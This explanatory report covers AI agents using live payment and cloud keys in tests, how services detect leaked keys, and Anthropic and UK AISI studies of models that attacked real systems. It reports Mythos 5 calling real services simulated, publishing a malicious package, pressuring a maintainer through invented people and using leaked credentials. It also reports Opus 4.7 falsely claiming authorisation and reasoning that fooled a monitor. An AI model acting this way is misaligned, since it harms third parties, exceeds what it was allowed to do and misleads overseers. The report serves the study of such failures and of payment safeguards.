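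GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, combines several of these signals. Its anomaly model evaluates the requests in an account and tracks factors such as the user, the location and the action requested, according to AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types*. When GuardDuty flags a request, it lists which factors were unusual for that user.

Another GuardDuty alert comes close to identifying tests by flagging requests from machines that run Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. AWS files the alert under "PenTest", short for penetration testing, but notes that attackers use Kali too, so the account holder has to find out whether the alert means an authorised test or a break-in. An agent testing only a shop's billing would probably run on an ordinary version of Linux and never trigger the alert.

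### Why production looks like a test environment

Some signs might suggest that a request came from a test environment. The environment is often a container at an unfamiliar address that starts up, installs some packages, sends a burst of requests and disappears a few minutes later.

Much production work looks like work in a test environment. A build server, which tests and publishes software automatically, often starts a fresh container for each job on a rented cloud machine, so its address may change each time. It may also hold live keys, because publishing a new version of a website changes real systems. Many companies also run their production websites in containers and add machines when traffic rises.

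Stripe lets businesses limit a key to a list of IP addresses, but its *Best practices for managing secret API keys* recommends this only for businesses that have stable outgoing addresses and a process for updating the list. A business without stable addresses will regularly send real payments from new ones.

Engineers also deliberately make test environments resemble production, because they would learn less about how the real system behaves by testing different software. Even a request from an engineer's laptop isn't necessarily a test, since she might use the laptop to issue a genuine refund when the website is down.

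### Searching for leaked keys

Much of the automatic protection that services offer starts with a search for keys in public places. GitHub searches public repositories and npm packages for strings that match known key formats. A company that issues keys can join GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* by supplying a pattern that matches its keys and an address for reports. When GitHub finds a match, it sends the company the string, the type of key and usually a link to the page.

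GitHub searches code, wikis, discussions and comments for leaked keys and forwards them to the participating companies that issued them. The company then checks the key and decides whether to revoke it, issue a new one or contact the owner, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*. More companies continue to join. In July 2026, GitHub announced in *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* that it would forward leaked keys to Resend, an email service.

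The program doesn't report keys in private repositories to the companies that issued them. If scanning is on in a private repository, GitHub alerts its administrators and the person who committed the key. Some credentials have two parts, and GitHub raises an alert only if both are in the same file, which reduces false alarms but misses pairs split across files. According to GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns*, GitHub reports AWS's long-lived access keys to AWS, but reports temporary session tokens only to the repository's users.

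Stripe receives GitHub's reports, as Paganini notes, and also searches package registries, websites and forums itself. According to Stripe's *Protecting against compromised API keys*, it alerts the owner of any secret key it finds and may automatically invalidate the key when it is highly confident that someone has compromised it. Stripe doesn't guarantee that it will find every leak.

The website study by Demir and colleagues gives some idea of how well this works. They found 654 strings in the format of a Stripe key, of which 277 still worked. Most of the other 377 were keys that had stopped working before the researchers checked, though it isn't clear how many Stripe had revoked and how many the owners had replaced.

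A search of source code would have missed many of the working keys that Demir and colleagues found across all services. In JavaScript, 62% of the exposures appeared only in the compiled files that a build tool produces for the live website.

The record is worse across all kinds of secrets. When GitGuardian retested the working secrets it had found in public code in 2025, 77% still worked.

### What happens to a key after a leak

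AWS limits an exposed key instead of disabling it, so that the account holder's systems can keep running. It attaches a quarantine policy to the key's user, opens a support case and sends an email. The policy, which AWS last edited in March 2026, blocks a long list of actions, including starting virtual servers, creating new users, deleting stored files and running AI models. Anyone with the key can still take any other action the account's permissions allow.

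AWS intends the policy to leave existing resources unaffected, but it also blocks reading stored files, which many applications do constantly. Some account holders will therefore probably learn of the leak when their website stops working.

AWS can quarantine a leaked key quickly. Xebia's *What happens when you leak AWS credentials* describes a trial in which an engineer at the IT consultancy deliberately published a key on GitHub. AWS attached an earlier version of its quarantine policy 67 seconds later, and 13 seconds after that, someone began using the key to list the account's contents. This was a single trial, with the key on the site where AWS's detection works best.

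Liu and Martucci (2024), in *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys*, announced that Google Cloud would disable leaked service account keys by default from 16 June 2024. Customers can opt out, because disabling a key may break their production systems. Google still notifies these customers of a leak, but it considers disabling the key only if it sees signs of abuse that harms Google Cloud.

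Google blocks Gemini API keys that it knows have leaked. According to Google's *Troubleshooting guide*, a program that sends one gets an error that begins "Your API key was reported as leaked". According to Leon, Google told Truffle Security in December 2025 that it had an internal system for finding leaked keys and had begun to restrict them. In *Using Gemini API keys*, Google promises to block leaked keys faster if they are the newer kind tied to service accounts.

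According to Paddle's *Secret scanning*, the payments company emails the account's owner about every leaked key that GitHub reports, and may revoke the key if the exposure is severe enough. It puts a key that someone is already misusing in its most serious category.

These searches find copies of the key in public places, so they don't need information about the requests that use it. The shop's engineer copied her live key from the website's settings into a container. Neither place was public, so no search would have found the key.

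Suppose the key had also been public, and Stripe had invalidated it the day before the test because of the leak. The agent's $40 charge would have failed, along with every payment on the shop's website, but Stripe would still have known nothing about the test.

These searches can also miss stolen keys. The altered LiteLLM packages that PyPI quarantined sent credentials straight to the attackers, so the keys didn't have to appear on any public page.

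### Credentials used away from their machine

GuardDuty can infer more about a request's origin when AWS knows which machine the credential belongs to. A company that rents a virtual server on EC2 can have AWS create temporary credentials for that server, so nobody needs to store a long-lived key on it. If a request with those credentials comes from outside AWS, GuardDuty raises an alert.

At first, someone could avoid this alert by using the credentials from a server in a different AWS account. In January 2022, AWS added a second alert for requests from an address that belongs to another account (AWS, 2022). It has since added similar alerts for Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, and then for ECS, which runs containers, according to Classmethod's *Amazon GuardDuty Can Now Detect Misuse of Leaked Amazon ECS Credentials*.

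Suppose the shop runs its website on EC2 and keeps its tests in a separate AWS account. An engineer copies the website's temporary credentials into the test account for her agent to use. The agent's requests then come from an address that belongs to the test account, and GuardDuty should raise an alert. This is probably the closest any of these systems comes to detecting a test that uses production credentials.

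Even here, AWS can detect only that the two accounts are different, not that the shop uses one of them for tests. If both accounts are under the same administrator, GuardDuty lowers the alert's severity from high to medium, although an accident like the engineer's is most likely to happen between two accounts of the same company.

Ordinary network arrangements can trigger the same alerts, such as routing all of a company's AWS traffic through one shared account or through equipment in its own offices. AWS suggests that companies with these arrangements create a rule to suppress the alerts. GuardDuty also stops raising the alert for a remote account if requests keep coming from it, because its model comes to classify them as expected. An agent that ran the same mistaken test every night could therefore stop triggering alerts.

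GuardDuty's alerts depend on how the agent got its credentials and where it runs. An agent on the website's own server, or on another server in the same account, would send requests from an expected place. A long-lived key isn't tied to a particular machine, so GuardDuty can rely only on its general anomaly model. GuardDuty alerts the account holder after AWS has received the request, which may be too late to prevent the damage.

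### Why most alarms would be false

Misuse is rare, so a service that tried to catch more of it by investigating every odd-looking request would get mostly false alarms, even with an accurate detector.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests from addresses that are new to the accounts, and 100 of those requests are misuse. Suppose also that its detector catches 99% of misuse and wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary requests, rates that real detectors would struggle to match.

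```
misuse flagged            = 99% of 100     =     99
ordinary requests flagged = 1% of 999,900  =  9,999
total alerts                               = 10,098
share of alerts that are right = 99 / 10,098 ≈ 1%
```

If a reviewer spent five minutes on each alert, finding 99 cases of misuse would take about 840 hours. If the service automatically blocked every flagged request, it would turn away about 100 ordinary requests for each case of misuse. For half of its alerts to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 ordinary requests.

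Combining signals helps if they are independent. With a second detector of the same quality, the service could act only when both raised an alert. Those joint alerts would include 98 cases of misuse and about 100 false alarms, so nearly half would be correct. But signals tend to change together. When the shop moves to a new hosting company, its address, software version and connection fingerprint may all change on the same day, and both detectors would then raise a false alarm.

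The same calculation can be written with odds:

```
odds after a signal = odds before × (how often misuse shows the signal
                                     / how often ordinary use shows it)
```

Before the alert, the odds of misuse were 1 to 9,999. The alert is 99 times as likely with misuse as with ordinary use, so it raises the odds to 1 to 101, which means the request is still probably innocent.

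The main problem in recognising tests is that a signal helps only if it is more common in tests than in real requests, or less common. If 80% of tests and 80% of real requests come from cloud servers, knowing that a request came from one doesn't change the odds that it is a test. The same is true of Stripe's code library if engineers use it equally in tests and in real requests. A service could collect much more data of this kind and still learn very little about a request's purpose.

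Demir and colleagues' search for keys shows how much a distinctive signal can help. Their tool's pattern for GitHub tokens matched any string of 40 hexadecimal characters, a format that websites also use for tracking numbers and many other things. Only 119 of about 1.9 million matches were working tokens. Keys for the messaging service Telegram consist of a number, a colon and a long code, a format few other strings share, and 186 of the 219 matches (85%) worked.

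Stripe's test prefix is a distinctive signal of the same sort, and Stripe can rely on it completely. A live key used in a test lacks that prefix, so Stripe has only the weaker signals to rely on.

### The theft at METR

An organisation that runs many tests can have trouble recognising even a large theft. In March 2026, an outside attacker stole a key from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One of its researchers had been running agents on a personal EC2 server, which the researcher had intentionally made reachable from the internet behind a Google login (METR, 2026). The server held a key to METR's account for publicly available models.

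The researcher had used AI to write the app on the server, and a flaw in the code silently switched off the login. For several days, anyone on the internet could use the app. An attacker found it and prompted one of the agents to reveal the key.

Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. The model company had given METR the credits, so METR didn't have to pay for them.

METR gives three reasons why it didn't notice sooner:

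- Its evaluations normally use very large amounts of model output, and its staff were accustomed to odd errors, including warnings about exceeding usage limits. Many of these warnings were spurious.
- Its internal dashboard didn't show all users the requests that the model company had turned away for exceeding those limits.
- Because the credits were free, spending had no natural ceiling, and at the time there was no way to set a limit on a key of this kind.

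METR eventually realised that the increase wasn't part of any evaluation. It traced the theft to the researcher's server, shut the server down, replaced the keys on it and notified the model company. It has since added spending alerts to keys where possible, started monitoring for unusual key use and tried to remove uninformative alerts.

At METR, a theft looked like testing, whereas the shop's test had looked like real business. In both cases, the missing information was the purpose of the requests. The model company could measure the usage of METR's account, but only METR knew which evaluations it was running and could see that none of them explained the rise.

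A sudden rise in spending is much better evidence of theft on a quiet account than on that of an unusual customer like METR. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a small team that usually spent $180 a month, so a simple check on spending could have caught the theft within hours.

Yankulin, in *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*, advises Google's customers that an abnormally high number of requests usually means someone has stolen the key. Such a rise is a sensible reason to investigate, but it is less reliable as evidence of theft, because software also gets stuck in loops, as the travel app on Replit did with keys its owner had supplied.

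### How far the claim should be weakened

A service can sometimes distinguish a test environment from production. Services can often detect a leaked key or an odd pattern of use, and with the right kind of credential, AWS can detect that a request came from the wrong machine. But a service can't tell from these signals that a plausible request was meant as a test.

Suppose the shop's agent had charged 500 customers $1 each within a minute, at three in the morning, from an IP address the shop had never used. A payment processor could reasonably pause those charges and contact the shop. This would prevent most of the harm, even though the processor wouldn't know whether the charges came from a thief, a bug or a test.

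The agent charged $40 to the saved card of a customer who had an unpaid invoice. The shop's website sends requests like that every day. This one came from a new IP address, which might have been a little suspicious, but a processor that blocked every such charge would also block real sales whenever a business changed its hosting.

A service could collect requests that account holders later reported as tests and train a model to recognise similar ones. The model might detect invented names, round amounts, or labels like the "+e2e" in the email addresses of Romain's fake customers. If it classified a deletion or a large payout as a likely test, the service could ask the account holder to confirm it, though at a checkout a wrong guess could lose the shop a sale.

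Such a model would probably detect the crudest tests but miss the most realistic ones. Engineers try to make their tests realistic, and when an agent runs a test on a real customer from a live account, the test is about as realistic as possible.

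## Why an agent may treat a live service as a simulation

An agent often has information that the service lacks, but some of what it believes about its surroundings comes from the people who set up the test, who can be wrong. The agent can also receive good evidence that a service is real and explain it away.

Both happened in the Anthropic incidents described earlier. All of those incidents occurred during capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking skills by giving the model a fictional scenario in which it has to retrieve a secret (the "flag") from another machine. The model was wrongly told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and it wasn't told which systems were off limits. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July 2026. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious.

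Billing agents aren't asked to attack companies, so we can't tell from these incidents how often ordinary tests go wrong. But the shop's agent was in a similar position, because its instructions described invented customers while its tool reached real ones.

### A test card at a real checkout

Anthropic was most concerned by the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, expecting its fictional target to install it. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. It spent hundreds of actions looking for a phone number to register the email address, and also looked for money to pay for the number.

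According to Anthropic's second report, published on 9 September 2026, Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency. When it reached a Stripe checkout page with a button to pay $1, it described the page as simulated and filled in a well-known test card number.

Mythos 5 was on the open internet, so the page was probably Stripe's own. That means the model probably entered a fake card on a real page, the reverse of the shop's accident. If the page was in live mode, Stripe would have declined that card, but it could have charged a working one.

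All the attempts to get money failed. In its two reports, Anthropic doesn't explain where the payment credentials came from or how the processors responded. The processors may have rejected the credentials as invalid, or a fraud check may have stopped the attempts. These two explanations would lead to quite different conclusions about how well the services were protected.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 eventually found a free email provider, opened a PyPI account and published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all run by security companies that check new packages for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to get into the company's live database. In its reasoning, the model still described the software it used for this as coming from "the simulation".

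### Two explanations

One explanation is that the operator gave the model false information. Anthropic favored this explanation in July, when it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (a harness is the software that runs the model). Exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic website isn't clear evidence that the model is on the real internet. A person told she was in a sealed exercise might also assume that a site resembling PyPI was part of it.

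Early in the run, Mythos 5 noted that PyPI's protection against bots seemed real, and that publishing there would then be a real attack and "NOT okay". It dismissed this possibility within one step, because it didn't recognise the organisations that issued the websites' security certificates, although they were genuine, and it took the machines' 2026 date as a sign that someone had staged the environment.

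The other explanation is that the model's reasoning favoured conclusions that let it continue. In September, Anthropic identified two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

Anthropic tested whether better evidence changed the model's conclusion, and whether a changed conclusion changed its actions. Both should have happened if false information were the whole explanation.

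### How Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence

Anthropic showed each result that Mythos 5's tools had returned during the incident to a separate copy of the model, without any context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning at the time, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only three results as real, about 1% of the total. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

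The gap is striking, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the original model. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, whereas the original model had to raise the question itself. Its operator had also assured it that there was no internet access. Some of the gap would appear even with a careful reasoner who trusted those instructions.

A second experiment is harder to explain that way. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publishing the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to around 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package at about action 1,400. The instructions stayed the same throughout, while the evidence that the internet was real kept growing.

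The figure fell after the first of two compactions, in which software replaces a long transcript with a summary so that it fits in the model's input. It jumped back to about 40% after the second compaction. Whether a long-running agent's earlier doubts carry over may therefore depend on what a summary includes.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. When Anthropic presented it as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or did less in only 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When Anthropic pressed it, it called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the estimate to 1–2%.

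### What changed its actions

To test what influenced the model's actions, Anthropic edited the transcript just before chosen points and reran the model from there, a method called resampling. Each rerun otherwise has the same instructions and history as the original, so a difference in behaviour should come from the edit.

In one set of reruns, the researchers added signs that the internet was real, such as details from genuine certificates. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of reruns without these signs and 88% with them. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns either way. In one rerun, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and continued anyway.

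A plainer message worked much better. Anthropic inserted a line stating that the machine at the other end was a live host on the public internet and not a replica. After that, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. This fits the false-information explanation fairly well, because the model mostly avoided the target once it was clearly labeled as real. But few real services carry such a clear label, and a Stripe checkout, for example, has none.

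Anthropic also tried reminding the model to use only the systems named in its task. When the reminder was the last thing in its input, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns, compared with none without a reminder. The share fell to 55% when one turn (a round of reasoning and action) followed the reminder, 45% with two turns and 40% with three.

The effect of an instruction faded within a few steps as the model's activity accumulated after it. Anthropic calls this momentum and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. If an engineer writes "don't touch real customers" at the top of a session, the instruction may have less effect hours later. A check in the payment tool just before each charge would be more dependable.

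### Three other models, three other mistakes

Claude Opus 4.7 never mistook its target for a simulation. After failing to find the flag, it came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one and attacked it in four runs. When Anthropic asked whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time. It also claimed 75% of the time to have authorisation, usually reasoning that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, the model admitted every time that its actions weren't permitted.

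More evidence that the company was real made little difference to Opus 4.7. In reruns, it acted against the company's website 69% of the time, and 67% when the researchers added a domain record showing that the business was several years old. A banner stating that access wasn't permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read information. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

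For an agent with a live payment key, the more relevant mistake may be assuming that whoever left the key within reach meant it to be used. The agent could make this mistake even if it knows that the key moves real money.

The second model was an unreleased one that Anthropic used for research. Its target machine had shut down after a 24-hour limit, so it looked for another and spent a long time testing whether the internet it had found was real. It wrongly concluded that the whole internet was a replica. Copies of the model that saw the evidence piece by piece judged 66% of it to be real, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

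Later the research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. In July, Anthropic found this somewhat reassuring because the research model was the newest of the three it had examined. But in reruns from the same point, only 5.5% stopped within ten actions, which made the original stop look more like luck. If the chance of stopping stayed at 5.5% for every further ten actions, about half of all runs would still be going after 120 actions. If the model tends to keep ignoring the company's name after ignoring it once, many runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

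An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised that the task was impossible and tried to end it, but the command for giving up didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and during this time it broke into a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise.

| Model | How it described its target | What had the most effect in reruns |
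|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | A notice that the host was live: no uploads by the original route |
| Research model | Part of a replica, until it recognised a real company | A statement that the situation was real, placed in its own reasoning: all reruns stood down |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | An operator's note prohibiting access: no further contact |
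| Early Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Anthropic ran no such test |

Giving the model a working way to quit might have prevented some of this. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model did so in every rerun, within four turns of losing its target.

### When the internet access was deliberate

A test by UK AISI helps to separate the two explanations because the institute gave its agents internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

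UK AISI reported in August 2026 that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most came from one attempt by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. The agent invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm.

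The same report describes an agent that left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts.

False information also played some part. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

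UK AISI then studied the incident in full simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often argued, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it agreed that an attack would harm real people. Results for other developers' models were similar but less pronounced.

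According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Mythos 5 never made the opposite mistake of arguing on bad grounds that a target was real. A model that was merely confused should sometimes err that way, which suggests that confusion alone doesn't explain the errors.

Anthropic ran its own replays for *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). From one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). When the researchers edited the model's notes beforehand to warn that real people could be harmed, the rate fell to 13%. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when it received explicit evidence that the developers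 were real (Infobae, *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real*, 2026).

UK AISI found no such benefit from a warning. Its researchers edited a summary of the model's work so far to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the attack rate didn't fall. The two teams edited different texts, and UK AISI's summary may have left the model already committed to its plan. That would fit the momentum Anthropic observed, but neither result shows whether this is the cause.

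### Which explanation holds up

False information clearly contributed to Anthropic's four incidents. The models couldn't have reached anyone without the faulty connection, and a correct description of the environment might have changed what they did once connected. But false information can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 reasoned in much the same way at UK AISI, where the internet access was intentional, and stronger evidence affected its writing far more than its actions.

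In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that real systems were simulations. In September, it said it regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now considers the incidents serious cases of known kinds of misalignment, though it found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they had done.

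It is unclear whether Mythos 5 knew the environment was real and was pretending otherwise. Anthropic looked for signs of this inside the model, mainly with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal activity into a written description. At the Stripe checkout, where the model wrote that the page was simulated, the description mentioned a real Stripe page. Across the run, the model called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and 44 of these (19%) came with some internal signal that it was real.

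This evidence is weak. The tool's descriptions can be false, and one such as "building a justification for continuing" may only restate what the model was openly writing. A second tool found that words of doubt, such as "perhaps", were active slightly more often than usual when the model called its environment simulated (11.6% of positions in the text, compared with 8.2%). Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive on their own. The case for biased reasoning is based on the reruns and doesn't depend on the results from these tools.

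An agent's reasoning may mislead operators who rely on it into thinking that the agent's actions are simulated. Anthropic tested a monitor, a Claude model that reviews transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it concluded from the reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

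The company that built the model ran most of these experiments. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, but had published no findings by early December 2026. Two other METR publications address different questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies on that risk report alone. METR's November report is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and is separate from its investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. For now, UK AISI's study is the main outside check, and it covers a different incident.

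### Where the habit may come from

Models learn much of their behaviour as agents through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Many of these tasks use imitation websites and applications. Anthropic suspects that this may make its models tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

In one training task, Mythos 5 had to buy a ticket and had no card of its own, but could see a colleague's. It noted that using the card without clear permission might be financial misuse, then used it on the grounds that this was a sandbox anyway. In other tasks it guessed card numbers or security codes. It was right that these websites were fake, but a model with this habit would do the same at a real checkout that it mistook for a fake one.

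Imitation websites can't fully explain this behaviour. It appeared in only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes and became rarer as training went on, so the training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently. Opus 5, a later model that behaves much better, showed a slightly higher rate than Mythos 5 on the relevant tasks at the end of training.

Anthropic is more confident in a different cause, which is that the released version of Mythos 5 wasn't trained on tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible. In these tasks, the model scores only by accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version with them and one without, and released the one without partly because employees found it more usable. It now calls that decision a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for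 the released model.

### Whether newer models do better

Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, with an exercise that the model could solve only by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's newest models at the time. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12%, and Opus 4.7 had a rate of 22% despite its part in the real incidents, so the ranking doesn't simply follow the age of the model.

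These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the software that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating that their environment was fake, which was true. A simulation also can't easily show what a model would do after wrongly concluding that a live service was fake.

In tests closer to everyday work, Anthropic gave the models software and data tasks that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70%, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to do this.

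Progress also varies by developer. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reported that the OpenAI model carried out such attacks more often than two of its predecessors.

Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why the newer Claude models improved, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The cause may be better training, or the models may notice they are being evaluated and behave more carefully because of it. If the second explanation is right, a good result in a simulated shop would be weak evidence of what the same agent would do with a live key in a real one.

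## Charges, refunds and cloud bills made with a live key

When an agent uses a live key during a test, the account holder can often undo part of what it did. A shop can cancel some card payments for free and refund others at a cost. It is much less likely to recover a mistaken refund, and a cloud provider can't undo computing it has already done.

### From charge to dispute

A card payment starts with an authorisation, in which the bank that issued the card confirms that the money is available and reserves it. The shop then captures the payment by claiming the reserved money. In settlement, the bank sends the money through the card network to the processor, which adds it to the shop's balance and later pays it out. Stripe normally authorises and captures a card payment in one step, so when the engineer's agent charged $40, there was probably no chance to cancel the payment before it was captured.

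A shop can also ask Stripe to authorise a payment without capturing the money yet, as hotels do before a guest arrives. Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method* gives a usual limit of seven days for online card payments. The limit is four days and 18 hours for a Visa payment that the shop starts without the customer, as the agent did. If nobody captures the money by then, the bank releases it.

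The shop can cancel the payment at no cost before capturing it. Once the payment has succeeded, the shop can only refund it, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. A refund issued soon after the charge may be a reversal, which removes the charge from the customer's statement. Reversals usually happen within two hours of the capture, according to Stripe's *How disputes work*. A later refund appears as a separate credit about 5–10 business days after the shop issues it.

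Stripe lets a shop cancel some card refunds for a short time, but only through Stripe's website, and only if the refund hasn't become a reversal. An agent that works through the API could therefore issue a card refund but not cancel it. Someone at the shop would have to notice the mistake and log in to cancel the refund.

Customers who don't recognise a charge can dispute it with their bank. Card networks typically allow 120 days for this, though Stripe's *Turning disputes into recovered revenue*, a talk for businesses, gives 540 days as the extreme. Stripe immediately takes the disputed amount and a fee from the shop's balance. NerdWallet's *Stripe Fees* lists the fee as $15 for Visa and Mastercard. The bank then decides the outcome, and the process can take two to three months. In most countries, Stripe keeps the fee even if the shop wins.

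| Stage | What the shop can still do | Likely cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised but not captured | Cancel the payment | None |
| Captured in the past two hours or so | Refund it, perhaps as a reversal | Possibly none |
| Captured earlier | Refund it | The processing fee |
| Card refund just issued | Sometimes cancel the refund on Stripe's website | None if it succeeds |
| Refund has reached the customer | Ask the customer to pay again | The refunded amount, unless they pay |
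| Customer has opened a dispute | Accept or contest it | The dispute fee, plus the payment if the shop loses |

Before a dispute begins, a bank sometimes warns the shop that a payment may be fraudulent. About 40% of these warnings on Visa and Mastercard payments turn into disputes if the shop doesn't refund the payment. A shop that knows a test made the charge should refund it straight away, because it can't issue a separate refund once a dispute opens. For shops that think the sale may have been genuine, Stripe advises that a refund at this stage probably isn't worthwhile if the charge is more than 35% above the dispute fee, or about $20 for a $15 fee.

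### 200 charges and 200 refunds

Suppose the shop's automated tests make 200 charges of $50 to customers' saved cards and then refund every charge. Stripe's standard US price starts at 2.9% plus 30 cents per successful card charge, according to its *Pricing built for any business model*.

```
fee per charge       = 2.9% of $50 + $0.30  =  $1.75
fees on 200 charges  = 200 × $1.75          =  $350
customers pay        = 200 × $50            =  $10,000
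customers get back   = 200 × $50            =  $10,000
shop's result        = $10,000 − $10,000 − $350  =  −$350
```

Every customer gets the full $50 back, and the shop loses $350 in fees. Stripe's *Understanding fees for refunded payments* explains that Stripe keeps its fees when a shop refunds a payment because banks and card networks often keep theirs.

The loss is $350 if Stripe treats all 200 as ordinary refunds. It could be smaller if the tests issue each refund within seconds, because many might then become reversals, for which Stripe withholds no fees. Stripe's support page on fees doesn't mention this exception, so a shop shouldn't count on it.

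The loss could be larger if some refunds are delayed. Stripe pays refunds from the shop's available balance, which excludes recent payments that are still pending. If the shop has $3,000 available, it can pay 60 refunds, and the other 140 have to wait. If ten of the waiting customers dispute the charge and the shop accepts the disputes, their banks return their money, but the shop pays $150 in dispute fees, which brings its loss to $500.

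Authorising the payments and cancelling them before capture would have avoided the fees. Customers might still have worried, because some banks' statements don't distinguish an authorisation hold from a completed payment.

### Refunds on genuine sales

Suppose instead that the engineer asks her agent to test the shop's returns process. With the live key, the agent lists past payments and refunds 200 genuine sales of $50. The customers receive $10,000 and keep what they bought. The shop also doesn't get back the $350 in fees it paid on those sales.

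Stripe caps the total refunds on a payment at the original amount and returns the money only to the payment method the customer used. An agent therefore can't use a refund to send the shop's money to a stranger, but it could still refund a large share of the shop's past sales.

Once the refunds arrive, the shop has to ask the customers to pay again. If 150 of the 200 agree, the shop recovers $7,500, pays $262.50 in new fees, and is still $2,762.50 worse off. Charging the saved cards without asking would be quicker but would probably lead to disputes.

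No incident described so far is a confirmed case of an agent in a test environment issuing real refunds with a live key. The closest are Romain's tests, which moved no money, and the Replit charges, which were for data. A refund case could easily have stayed private, since a shop gains little by publicising one. The rules show what such a mistake would cost but not how often it happens.

### What an idempotency key prevents

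An idempotency key is a label that stops a repeated request from acting twice. It has nothing to do with the API key. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, it works as follows:

1. The shop's software makes up a unique label, usually a random one, and sends it with the charge.
2. Stripe makes the charge and saves the result under that label.
3. If the connection fails before the response arrives, the software can't tell whether the charge went through, so it sends the request again with the same label.
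4. Stripe recognises the label and returns the saved result instead of charging the customer again.

If a request reuses a label with different details, such as a new amount, Stripe returns an error.

Labeling each request lets Stripe recognize a retry after a faulty connection and avoid charging the customer twice, but it doesn't prevent a mistaken first charge. If an agent charges 50 customers by mistake, each request has a different label, and Stripe processes all 50.

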